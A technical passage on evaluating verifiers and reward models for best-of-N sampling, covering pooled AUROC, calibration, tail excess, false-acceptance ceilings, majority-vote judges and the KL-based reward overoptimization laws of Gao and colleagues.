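AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Within one prompt, it is the same as rank accuracy. Researchers often pool candidates from many prompts, and the pooled AUROC also rises when a verifier scores answers to easy prompts higher than answers to hard ones. For example, a verifier could give every answer to an easy prompt the same high score and every answer to a hard prompt the same low score. If the generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the prompts and 10%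 on the hard half, this verifier's pooled AUROC is 0.90, but best-of-N accuracy stays at 50% for every N because all answers to the same prompt are tied.

*UniScale* (2026), a method for choosing both the model and the amount of sampling for a query, cites a pooled AUROC of 0.807 over 105,840 samples from 210 questions as evidence that the verifier's score is a stable signal for ranking and selection. This figure shows that the score separates correct from wrong answers across the whole set, but not how well it separates answers to the same question or how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar measured the effect of pooling on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The AUROC was 0.79 when pooled and 0.75 within tasks, because the verifier tended to give higher scores on tasks that the generator solved more often.

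When a calibrated verifier gives answers a score of 0.8, 80% of them are right. Despite its name, the calibration curve Q(u) uses only the order of the scores. Squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1 would make a calibrated verifier miscalibrated, but it would still select the same answers because their order would not change.

Perfect calibration within every prompt would prevent a decline, since a higher score would always mean a higher chance of being correct, but a small average error is not enough. Expected calibration error, a common summary, groups candidates by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. Suppose the verifier in the example assigns 0.1 + 0.8u to every candidate. This score is exactly right for 99% of them and too high by about 0.85 for the rest, so the expected calibration error is only 0.0085.

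Calibration can also get much worse while selection improves. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested Probe, a small network that estimates from the generator's internal states whether an answer is correct. They combined Probe with weighted voting, which adds up the scores of candidates that reach the same answer and then rescales the totals for each problem to sum to 1. With four candidates for each olympiad-level problem in Omni-MATH, weighted voting changed the results as follows.

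| Omni-MATH, N = 4 | Probe alone | Probe with weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all candidates | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.270 |
| Accuracy of the selected answer | 28.85% | 29.10% |

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the pass-or-fail truth, doubled, while selection became very slightly more accurate. The rescaling probably explains much of this contrast. It forces the totals to sum to 1 even when all four answers are wrong, which makes comparisons between problems unreliable but cannot change which answer ranks first within a problem. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured calibration on the selected answers alone, since a user wants to know how far to trust the answer returned.

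### Choosing k and counting labels

The top 1/N of the ranking is the natural band to examine for a system that draws N candidates. The winner comes from this band about 63% of the time, and from the top 3/N about 95% of the time. In a pool of K candidates, the top 1/N contains k = K/N candidates. With 32 candidates per prompt, the top 2, 4 and 8 correspond to N of roughly 16, 8 and 4.

A band that is too wide can hide a defect in the verifier. In the worked example, precision is 78% among the top 1/8 of candidates, which suggests a good verifier, but only 35% among the top 1/64, well below the base accuracy of 49%. A band much narrower than 1/N is also a problem, because it covers candidates that seldom win at the chosen N and leaves fewer labels to average.

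The sign of the tail excess shows whether the top candidates are better than a random pick, but not whether accuracy has passed its peak. In the example, the top sixteenth has a precision of 74%, which is a tail excess of +25 points, but accuracy at N = 16 is already two points below its maximum. To find the peak, evaluators need Q at several quantiles or the accuracy curve.

A narrower band requires a larger pool. A pool of N candidates per prompt puts only one in the top 1/N, while a pool of 4N puts four there. With N = 1,000 and 500 prompts, a pool of 4N means generating and scoring two million candidates in total. Estimating the precision requires gold labels for only the top four per prompt, or 2,000 candidates. If evaluators labelled candidates at random instead, they would need about two million labels to get 2,000 in the same band. Labelling only the top band therefore saves a lot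 of work when people provide the labels, but little when a program can check every answer.

Computing tail excess also requires the base accuracy, which can be estimated by labeling four random candidates per prompt. This takes another 2,000 labels and gives a standard error of at most about 1.1 points for those prompts.

Evaluators can estimate the whole accuracy curve without labelling every candidate by sampling from bands of ranks that double in width. With a pool of 4,096, they label the top 8 candidates, 4 random ones from ranks 9 to 16, 4 from ranks 17 to 32, and so on down to the bottom half. This takes 44 labels per prompt, or 22,000 for 500 prompts. Each sampled label also represents unlabelled candidates in its band, so the estimates are unbiased but noisier than those from a fully labelled pool.

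The number of prompts still limits how accurately precision can be estimated. If the top four candidates for a prompt are usually all correct or all wrong, and precision is near 50%, 500 prompts give a 95% interval of about 4.4 points either way. Halving that interval takes four times as many prompts. Tail excess is often easier to estimate than precision, because subtracting each prompt's base accuracy removes much of the variation in difficulty. In one of Gui and colleagues' tests on 500 problems, the interval for the tail excess of the top 1% was only about 1.8 points either way, although they had labelled all 256 answers to each problem.

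### Tests on mathematics answers

That test showed the one clear decline in Gui and colleagues' maths experiments, described earlier, in which the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given only the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated all the answers in advance, so the candidates and their gold labels were the same in every condition and only the ranking could differ.

Q changed as the theory requires. When the problem was included, the top 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than the average answer. When it was left out, the top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average (interval 1.3 to 4.8 points).

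Removing the problem text also changed the format, which may also have contributed to the result, though the missing text seems the obvious cause. The reward model normally receives the problem as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply, but in the answer-only condition the answer became the user's message. Two controls kept the usual format. One replaced the problem with a note saying it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with a different problem. The researchers ran both controls on Tulu and on Skywork Qwen3-4B, a reward model that had shown no decline.

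| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Problem and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu | Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu | Problem omitted, format kept | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu | Wrong problem | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
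| Skywork | Problem and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Problem omitted, format kept | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Wrong problem | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

Excesses and drops are in percentage points, and the peaks come from the values of N on the researchers' grid.

Omitting the problem caused no clear decline when the format stayed the same, so the missing text alone cannot explain the result. The change of role in the conversation may have caused it, alone or together with the missing text, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities. The result also depends on the task. On GSM8K, Tulu showed no clear decline in the answer-only format, even though its rank accuracy there was slightly lower, at 56.9%.

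In the failing condition, the top-ranked 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were 2.6 percentage points less likely to box a final answer. When the problem was included, the top answers were 8.4 points more likely to box one. A program assigned the gold labels by extracting the boxed answer and comparing it with the reference, so some of the additional errors at the top may be solutions that never stated a final answer in the required form. These correlations don't establish what the reward model was responding to.

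This failure also extended well below the top 1% of the ranking. The exact calculation puts the peak at N = 3, so Q turns near the 75th percentile. Rank accuracy also fell by 16 points, so an ordinary benchmark could have revealed the problem. The case still confirms that falling accuracy comes with a falling Q.

The table shows small discrepancies between rank accuracy and tail excess. With the wrong problem attached, Skywork had a higher rank accuracy than Tulu but a lower tail excess. However, Tulu's interval is wide enough that differences of two points could be noise.

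### Tests on public data

Gui and colleagues measured tail excess for the 65 public combinations of reward model and task, using the top four of the 32 answers. This top eighth of the ranking matters most near N = 8. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, the same MBPP+ cases whose accuracy curves looked most worrying. It was not negative in any combination for the other tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

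For the four reward models that did best at N = 1, the drop in performance from N = 1 to N = 32 is the tail excess for k = 1, because at N = 32 the system always returns the top-ranked answer in the pool. Comparing this with the tail excess for the top four answers shows whether errors become more concentrated near the top.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Tail excess, top four | Tail excess, top one |
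|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | −11.4 points | −17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | −15.7 points | −16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | −6.8 points | −7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −3.9 points | −4.5 points |

For InternLM2-7B, the top-ranked answer is clearly worse than the top four as a group. For the other models, the two are close. The loss for InternLM2-1.8B was no longer significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested, so the evidence for harm from N = 1 is firm for only three models.

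The remaining two, Eurus-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B, which peaked at N = 2, had smaller tail excesses of −1.4 and −2.8 points.

The number of negative combinations changed slightly with k. With the top two answers, all six combinations stayed negative, and a seventh, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, became negative. With the top eight, Eurus moved to +0.3 points and the other five stayed negative. The signs were the same across 200 random orderings of tied answers. To check that the measure can detect a poor verifier, the researchers included a deliberately naive rule based on verbosity, and its tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

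The six reward models also had low rank accuracy on MBPP+, and the two measures predicted failures about equally well on these data. A simulation shows that their predictions can differ. One verifier ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, more than any reward model in the maths experiments, but its accuracy peaked at N = 32 and then declined.

Like the drop in accuracy, tail excess depended heavily on the generator. On MBPP+, Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points for answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 points for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. The signs for the other five reward models also differed between generators. Since these models date from 2024, the rate of 6 in 65 is weak evidence about current systems.

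The wrong programs that reached the top four looked more polished than the other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, typically had three more lines, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to document it. They were also 12.8 percentage points more likely to include an explanation outside the code, and 13.3 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions (statements that check a program's results when it runs). All six reward models scored the same stored answers, so their results are not independent.

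## Pass-or-fail verifiers and the limit set by false positives

A program either passes its unit tests or fails them, so the tests can't rank the programs that pass. With this kind of verifier, best-of-N returns a random accepted candidate, which is equivalent to sampling one candidate at a time and returning the first that passes. If none of the N candidates passes, the system abstains, or returns no answer.

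### The success formula and its ceiling

Three probabilities describe the system on a single task. Each sample from the generator is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability T, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability F, the false acceptance rate. A sample is therefore both correct and accepted with probability a = Tp, and accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = Tp + F(1 − p).

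The system succeeds on attempt j if the verifier rejected the first j − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)^(j−1), and the next one is correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding these probabilities for attempts 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proved this formula for a random pick among the accepted candidates and extended it to mixtures of generators. The first factor, a/s, is the precision of accepted candidates, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy approaches a/s and never exceeds it.

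Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct samples and 2% of wrong ones. The table compares two tasks, one where 5% of samples are correct and one where 0.5% are.

| Correct samples | N | Coverage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| 5% | 10 | 40.1% | 34.0% | 14.4% | 51.6% |
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% | 70.2% | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 70.3% | 29.7% | under 0.1% |
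| 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 17.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 39.4% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 8.5% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 99.3% | 18.4% | 81.6% | under 0.1% |

With the same verifier, the ceiling is about 70% on the first task and 18% on the second. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are (T/F) · p/(1 − p). This verifier multiplies the generator's odds by 45, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into better than 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 199 into only about 1 to 4. A low false acceptance rate is therefore reassuring only if it is well below the share of correct samples.

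On the first task, the ceiling is 70% when the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. Accepting 80% of correct candidates instead of 90% lowers the ceiling only to 68%, while accepting 4% of wrong ones instead of 2% lowers it to 54%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests this kind of limit. The researchers paired 12 generators with 12 language-model verifiers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem, keeping the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. They used a single round of verification to estimate how much resampling should improve each pair. The estimate matched the measured improvement much better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since it describes the limit at many attempts.

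### Why accuracy levels off but a reward can fall

Accepted candidates are all tied, so selection among them does not get stricter as the pool grows, as it does when candidates are selected by score. A larger pool only raises the chance that something passes. Accuracy on each task therefore rises and then flattens, and the average over tasks cannot fall either. If the system returns a rejected candidate when none pass, instead of abstaining, accuracy starts at p and still cannot fall as long as T is at least F. This argument assumes that samples for the same task are independent, so it may fail if the generator keeps producing near-copies of the same answer.

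Once a candidate has passed, further samples cannot improve the expected result, so the system can stop. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, which hides much of the harm in the table. On the harder task, going from 10 to 100 samples adds 13 points of correct answers and 57 points of wrong ones. To count that harm, let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost c points and an abstention earn nothing. The expected reward is

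(1 − (1 − s)^N) · [a/s − c(1 − a/s)].

The bracket does not depend on N, so every extra sample raises the expected reward on that task if precision is above c/(1 + c) and lowers it if precision is below. Below that threshold, it is best not to attempt the task. Giving partial credit v for abstaining and nothing for an error has the same effect, with v as the break-even precision.

The average reward peaks at an intermediate N only when it mixes tasks on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark resemble the first task in the table and half the second, with c = 1. Tasks of the first kind usually get an accepted answer sooner, so their gains come early and the losses from the second kind come later. The average reward peaks at N = 13 and is negative from N = 36 onward, while accuracy rises from 23% at N = 13 to 44% at N = 100.

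### Unit tests on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling for real unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 2026). They used HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, and MBPP, the original version of MBPP+. The original tests were the verifier, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ provided the gold labels. Removing tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

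The generators included older models such as CodeGen and Vicuna-7B, the Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Command families, and GPT-4o. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. In one false positive, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. The extended tests included decimals and exposed the mistake.

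The share of a model's accepted programs that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's single-sample accuracy. Several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, no matter how many times they were resampled against the original tests.

Weak tests on some tasks caused much of this gap. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the relationship was stronger within those groups. The ceilings of the weakest models are less certain. Even after 1,000 samples per HumanEval+ task, Command Light had produced no accepted program for a substantial fraction of the tasks, so the researchers computed upper and lower bounds by assuming that all or none of the missing programs would be correct.

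They then scored each number of attempts K up to 200, giving 1 point for a correct program, subtracting 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a false positive, and giving 0 points when no program passed. They did not subtract anything for compute. With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was at most 5 for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

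The best K varied much more across models when the penalty for errors was low. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with K. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference. Their result therefore supports a small K when the penalty for errors is high, but it does not give a general limit on sampling.

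### Stronger generators and more convincing errors

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs in 2026 and found that tests accepted wrong programs more often when they came from stronger models. On HumanEval+, the false acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false acceptance was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+. On CodeContests, false acceptance also rose with model strength across three generators.

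Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two "false positive rates" have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues' main comparison uses the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar uses the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises as models improve. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are more likely to pass the tests.

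For illustration, assume that Vicuna-7B solves 10% of tasks and GPT-4o 87%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's false acceptance rates, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's, even though the tests catch a smaller share of GPT-4o's errors.

For verifiers that accept any answer above a score threshold, Iyengar found that the rise depends on the threshold chosen. He compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher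 overall, whether right or wrong. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator has to measure the tests' false acceptance rate again and may need to write better tests.

### Why false acceptances concentrate on hard tasks

A verifier's precision is lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, even at the same false acceptance rate. Resampling makes this worse because easy tasks usually yield an accepted answer within a few attempts, so the tasks that still need samples are mostly hard.

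Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two kinds of task, using values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The generator solves easy tasks in 87% of its attempts and the other tasks in 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results for the first three attempts.

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unresolved | Wrong programs among those accepted on this attempt |
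|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

An attempt is worth making only if the wrong share is below 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for an error divided by the gain from a correct answer. If the penalty equals the gain, the limit is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. If c is 2, the limit is 33%, and one attempt is best. If c is 10, the limit is 9%, and even the first attempt is not worth making.

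In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied a system that shares a budget of attempts among many problems and stops working on a problem once the verifier accepts an answer. The system uses past results from a related model to direct attempts towards problems that look solvable. Bae added verifier errors on four sets of problems with average pass rates of 1% to 9%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. A false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain from directing the attempts, and a rate of 5% removed almost all of it. At 5%, the verifier has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 16 attempts at a problem the generator can never solve. Rejecting 20% of correct answers, however, did not noticeably reduce the gain.

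Learned verifiers may also be less accurate on hard problems. Bae found that most of the stored reward models barely separated correct answers from wrong ones on MATH-500 and GPQA problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. With such a verifier, a threshold strict enough to reject most wrong answers also rejects most correct ones.

The false acceptance rate is not always higher on hard tasks. Iyengar found that a language-model verifier for software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which counteracts the tendency of errors to concentrate on hard ones. Whether the rate rises or falls with difficulty has to be measured for each verifier.

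In a small experiment in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, a 270-million-parameter model was used to continue negative movie reviews with positive text. A reward model accepted the top-scoring continuation if its score was above zero, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the gold labels. Between N = 1 and N = 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average gold score also rose. The rate of false acceptances is less clear than the increase, because the study reports a test set of 1,000 prompts, but 210 false acceptances at its reported precision of 88% would require about 1,750 accepted answers.

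The researchers then raised the acceptance threshold as N grew, so that the chance of at least one of N samples passing on a hard prompt stayed the same as the chance of a single sample passing at a threshold of zero. The threshold was 0.26 at N = 4 and 0.75 at N = 32. Generating two batches of 16 with this rule cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and lowered the average gold score only from 0.486 to 0.466.

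### When asking more judges lowers precision

Because a language-model judge's verdicts vary between runs, developers often ask several times and follow the majority. Let T_k and F_k be the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of k calls, where k is odd. The ceiling on a task becomes

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k).

Using k calls instead of one lowers this ceiling exactly when F_k/F_1 is greater than T_k/T_1. Iyengar, who derived the condition, points out that a higher false acceptance rate does not necessarily lower the ceiling, because majority voting may raise the true acceptance rate by a larger factor.

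In his example, 40% of samples are correct, and 60% of the wrong answers are convincing. Each call accepts a convincing wrong answer with probability 0.75 and any other wrong answer with probability 0.05. One call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a large majority vote accepts 60%, because it nearly always accepts the convincing ones. If the judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and never accept the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each call instead accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, a large vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

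Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call used one of the eight at random.

| Nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Effect on the ceiling | fell on 61% of tasks | rose on 86% of tasks |
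| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, in points | between −0.3 and +0.1 | +1.2 at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

On MATH-500, many wrong answers get past most of the judges. The extra calls lowered the ceiling on most tasks but raised it on others, so in practice they neither helped nor hurt overall. On GPQA, most calls tended to reject wrong answers, and voting strengthened that tendency.

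The gain on GPQA applies when the number of candidates is fixed. When Iyengar counted each judge call and each generated answer equally against the budget, always using nine calls was 3.8 points worse on GPQA than the best split of the budget between the two, and always using one call was 2.6 points worse.

### What to report

A test of a pass-or-fail verifier should report the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each N, all of which can be computed from a stored candidate pool. If the verifier accepts A of the K candidates for a task, the chance of abstaining at N is C(K − A, N)/C(K, N). When the system answers, its chance of being correct is the share of the A accepted candidates that are correct. For example, if 6 of 100 candidates pass and 4 of those 6 are correct, the system at N = 10 is right 32% of the time, wrong 16% and abstains 52%.

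A verifier with high precision can still lower overall success if its abstention rate is high. In Iyengar's study of software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting the patch only if a verifier scored it at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

Evaluators should report true and false acceptance rates separately for easy and hard tasks. With rates pooled over all tasks, Iyengar's model predicted that nine judge calls would raise GPQA success by 10 points at N = 64, about twice the actual gain. Evaluators should also state how many wrong samples each false acceptance rate is based on. Finding no false acceptances among 200 independent wrong samples is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%. If 0.5% of samples are correct and the verifier accepts 90%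 of them, the ceiling could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

Evaluators should calculate the ceiling for each task and then average the ceilings. In the benchmark that mixes the two invented tasks equally, 56% of all accepted samples are correct, but the average ceiling is 44%. The 56% figure is too high because easier tasks supply most of the accepted samples, whereas at large N every task counts equally. If a task has no accepted samples, its ceiling is unknown. Evaluators can follow Stroebl and colleagues and give a range for the average, counting such tasks first as 0 and then as 1.

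## KL distance as a measure of selection pressure

Researchers often use KL distance instead of N to measure how far selection moves a system's answers from the generator's usual ones. KL distance also applies to models trained against a verifier, which have no N.

KL distance, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of answers the system returns to a prompt differs from the distribution of answers the generator writes. It is the average, over returned answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before, and its unit is the nat. If selection changes nothing, the KL distance is 0. If the system returns a random answer from the top tenth of the ranking, each of those answers is ten times as likely as before, so the KL distance is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. It isn't a true distance, because swapping the two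 distributions can change its value.

### The formula for best-of-N

Best-of-N roughly picks from the top 1/N of the ranking, which suggests a KL distance of log N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post, starts from this guess and gives the exact value as

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1), while a single sample's quantile has density 1. If no two answers have the same score, an answer at quantile u is therefore N u^(N−1) times as likely to win as to be generated. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor among winners, which is log N plus (N − 1) times their average log u. The average log u is the integral of log u · N u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which equals −1/N, so the KL distance is log N − (N − 1)/N.

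The subtracted term accounts for cases where the best of N samples falls outside the top 1/N of answers. Best-of-100 has the same KL distance as a random pick from the top 2.7% of answers.

| N | KL distance in nats | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

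At large N, each additional nat of KL distance requires about 2.72 (e) times as many samples. One nat requires about 6 samples, two require 19 and three require 54. Going from nine nats to ten raises the total from 22,000 to 60,000.

Changing the horizontal axis stretches some parts of a curve and compresses others, but it doesn't change the height of the peak or the size of the drop. If the axis ends at N = 10,000, the first 100 samples take up 1% of its width on a linear scale, 44% on a KL scale, and 66% on a square root of KL scale. The GSM8K curve from Cobbe and colleagues peaks near 400 samples, or 5.0 nats. If the plot ends at 3,200 samples, or 7.1 nats, the declining part fills seven-eighths of a linear axis but less than a third of a KL axis. A KL axis can therefore make a decline look short even when it covers most of the pool sizes a developer could choose.

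### The 2022 experiments on overoptimization

The best-known curves on this axis come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how true quality changes as selection against a reward model becomes stricter. The researchers needed far more quality judgments than they could afford from people, so they used a large reward model instead.

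This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The generator, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. In each pair, the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were the verifiers under test.

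The researchers shifted the scores so that a single sample averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means selected answers are half a standard deviation better than single samples, if the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues noted in the 2023 conference version that this design can give only a lower bound on overoptimization.

For best-of-N, the average gold reward R closely followed

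R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance.

The coefficient α sets the initial slope, and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The researchers chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results well. They had less success modeling the proxy's own score, which looked almost linear in d but did not fit a straight line well.

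The law describes averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much more erratic. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the top answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At both N = 100 and N = 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

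### Where the fitted curve peaks

Written out, the law is R = αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β).

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL distance is α²/(4β²) and the reward is α²/(4β). A figure caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β), the peak's position, as the maximum gold score. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL distance.

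For an invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 147 samples. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take 24 million samples. For a second proxy with the same α but β = 0.20, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| N | Gold reward with β = 0.25 | Gold reward with β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
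| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Lowering β by a fifth multiplies the best N by almost ten, so a small error in a fitted coefficient leads to a large error in the estimated best N, even if the fit looks good on a KL axis. At N = 4, where data are easiest to collect, the two proxies differ by only 0.03.

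### How the coefficients changed

With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, α and β both changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. β fell as the proxies grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Larger proxies also reached higher gold scores. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert describes the larger proxies' curves as turning downward later and more gently.

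More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. At N = 1,000, proxies with similar validation loss tended to reach similar gold scores, regardless of proxy size and amount of data. The researchers regarded this as weak evidence that validation loss predicts robustness.

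A larger generator made less difference. Selection improved a 6-billion-parameter generator's answers less because they were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as with a smaller generator, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Random noise in the proxy can explain part of that gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. As selection raises the proxy score, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of that increase, equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls.

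A decline requires another kind of error, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, and selection would then favour answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They connect the noise with α and this error with β. This reading is plausible, but a good fit doesn't confirm it, since other combinations of errors could produce a similar curve.

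The square root has some theoretical basis. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that a shift of KL nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2KL), if the generator's scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The bound holds for any method of optimization and agrees with the earlier estimate for the highest of n bell-curve draws. However, it doesn't explain the −βd² term, which comes from fitting data. That term also can't keep describing a share of correct answers as d grows, because a share can't fall below zero.

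### Reinforcement learning follows a different law

Gao and colleagues also used the proxies to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to write high-scoring answers more often. A trained model has no N to put into a formula, so researchers estimate its KL distance by sampling answers from it and averaging the difference between each answer's log probability under the trained model and under the original one.

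The gold reward then followed

R = d(α − β log d),

with different values of α and β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. The gain disappears at e times that d, or 7.4 times the peak's KL distance, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. As the researchers point out, the law probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. They could use the same α for every proxy size, with only β changing.

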